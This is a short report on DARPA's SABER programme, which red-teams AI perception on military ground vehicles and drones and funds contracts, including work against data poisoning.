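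DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes rules that are better suited to testing against an adaptive intruder than a fixed list of attacks is. It says the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so that DARPA can measure how much access helps an attacker. The ground vehicles carry colour cameras and lidar, and the drones carry colour and thermal cameras. The team has to consider how its attacks affect several sensors, so fooling one camera may not be enough.

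AFCEA describes four months of planning, then four exercises over nine months. The red team is to improve its methods by testing them repeatedly on uncrewed ground vehicles. These exercises could measure how well an attack works at first and how much it improves with practice.

SABER's public record so far consists mainly of plans and contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.
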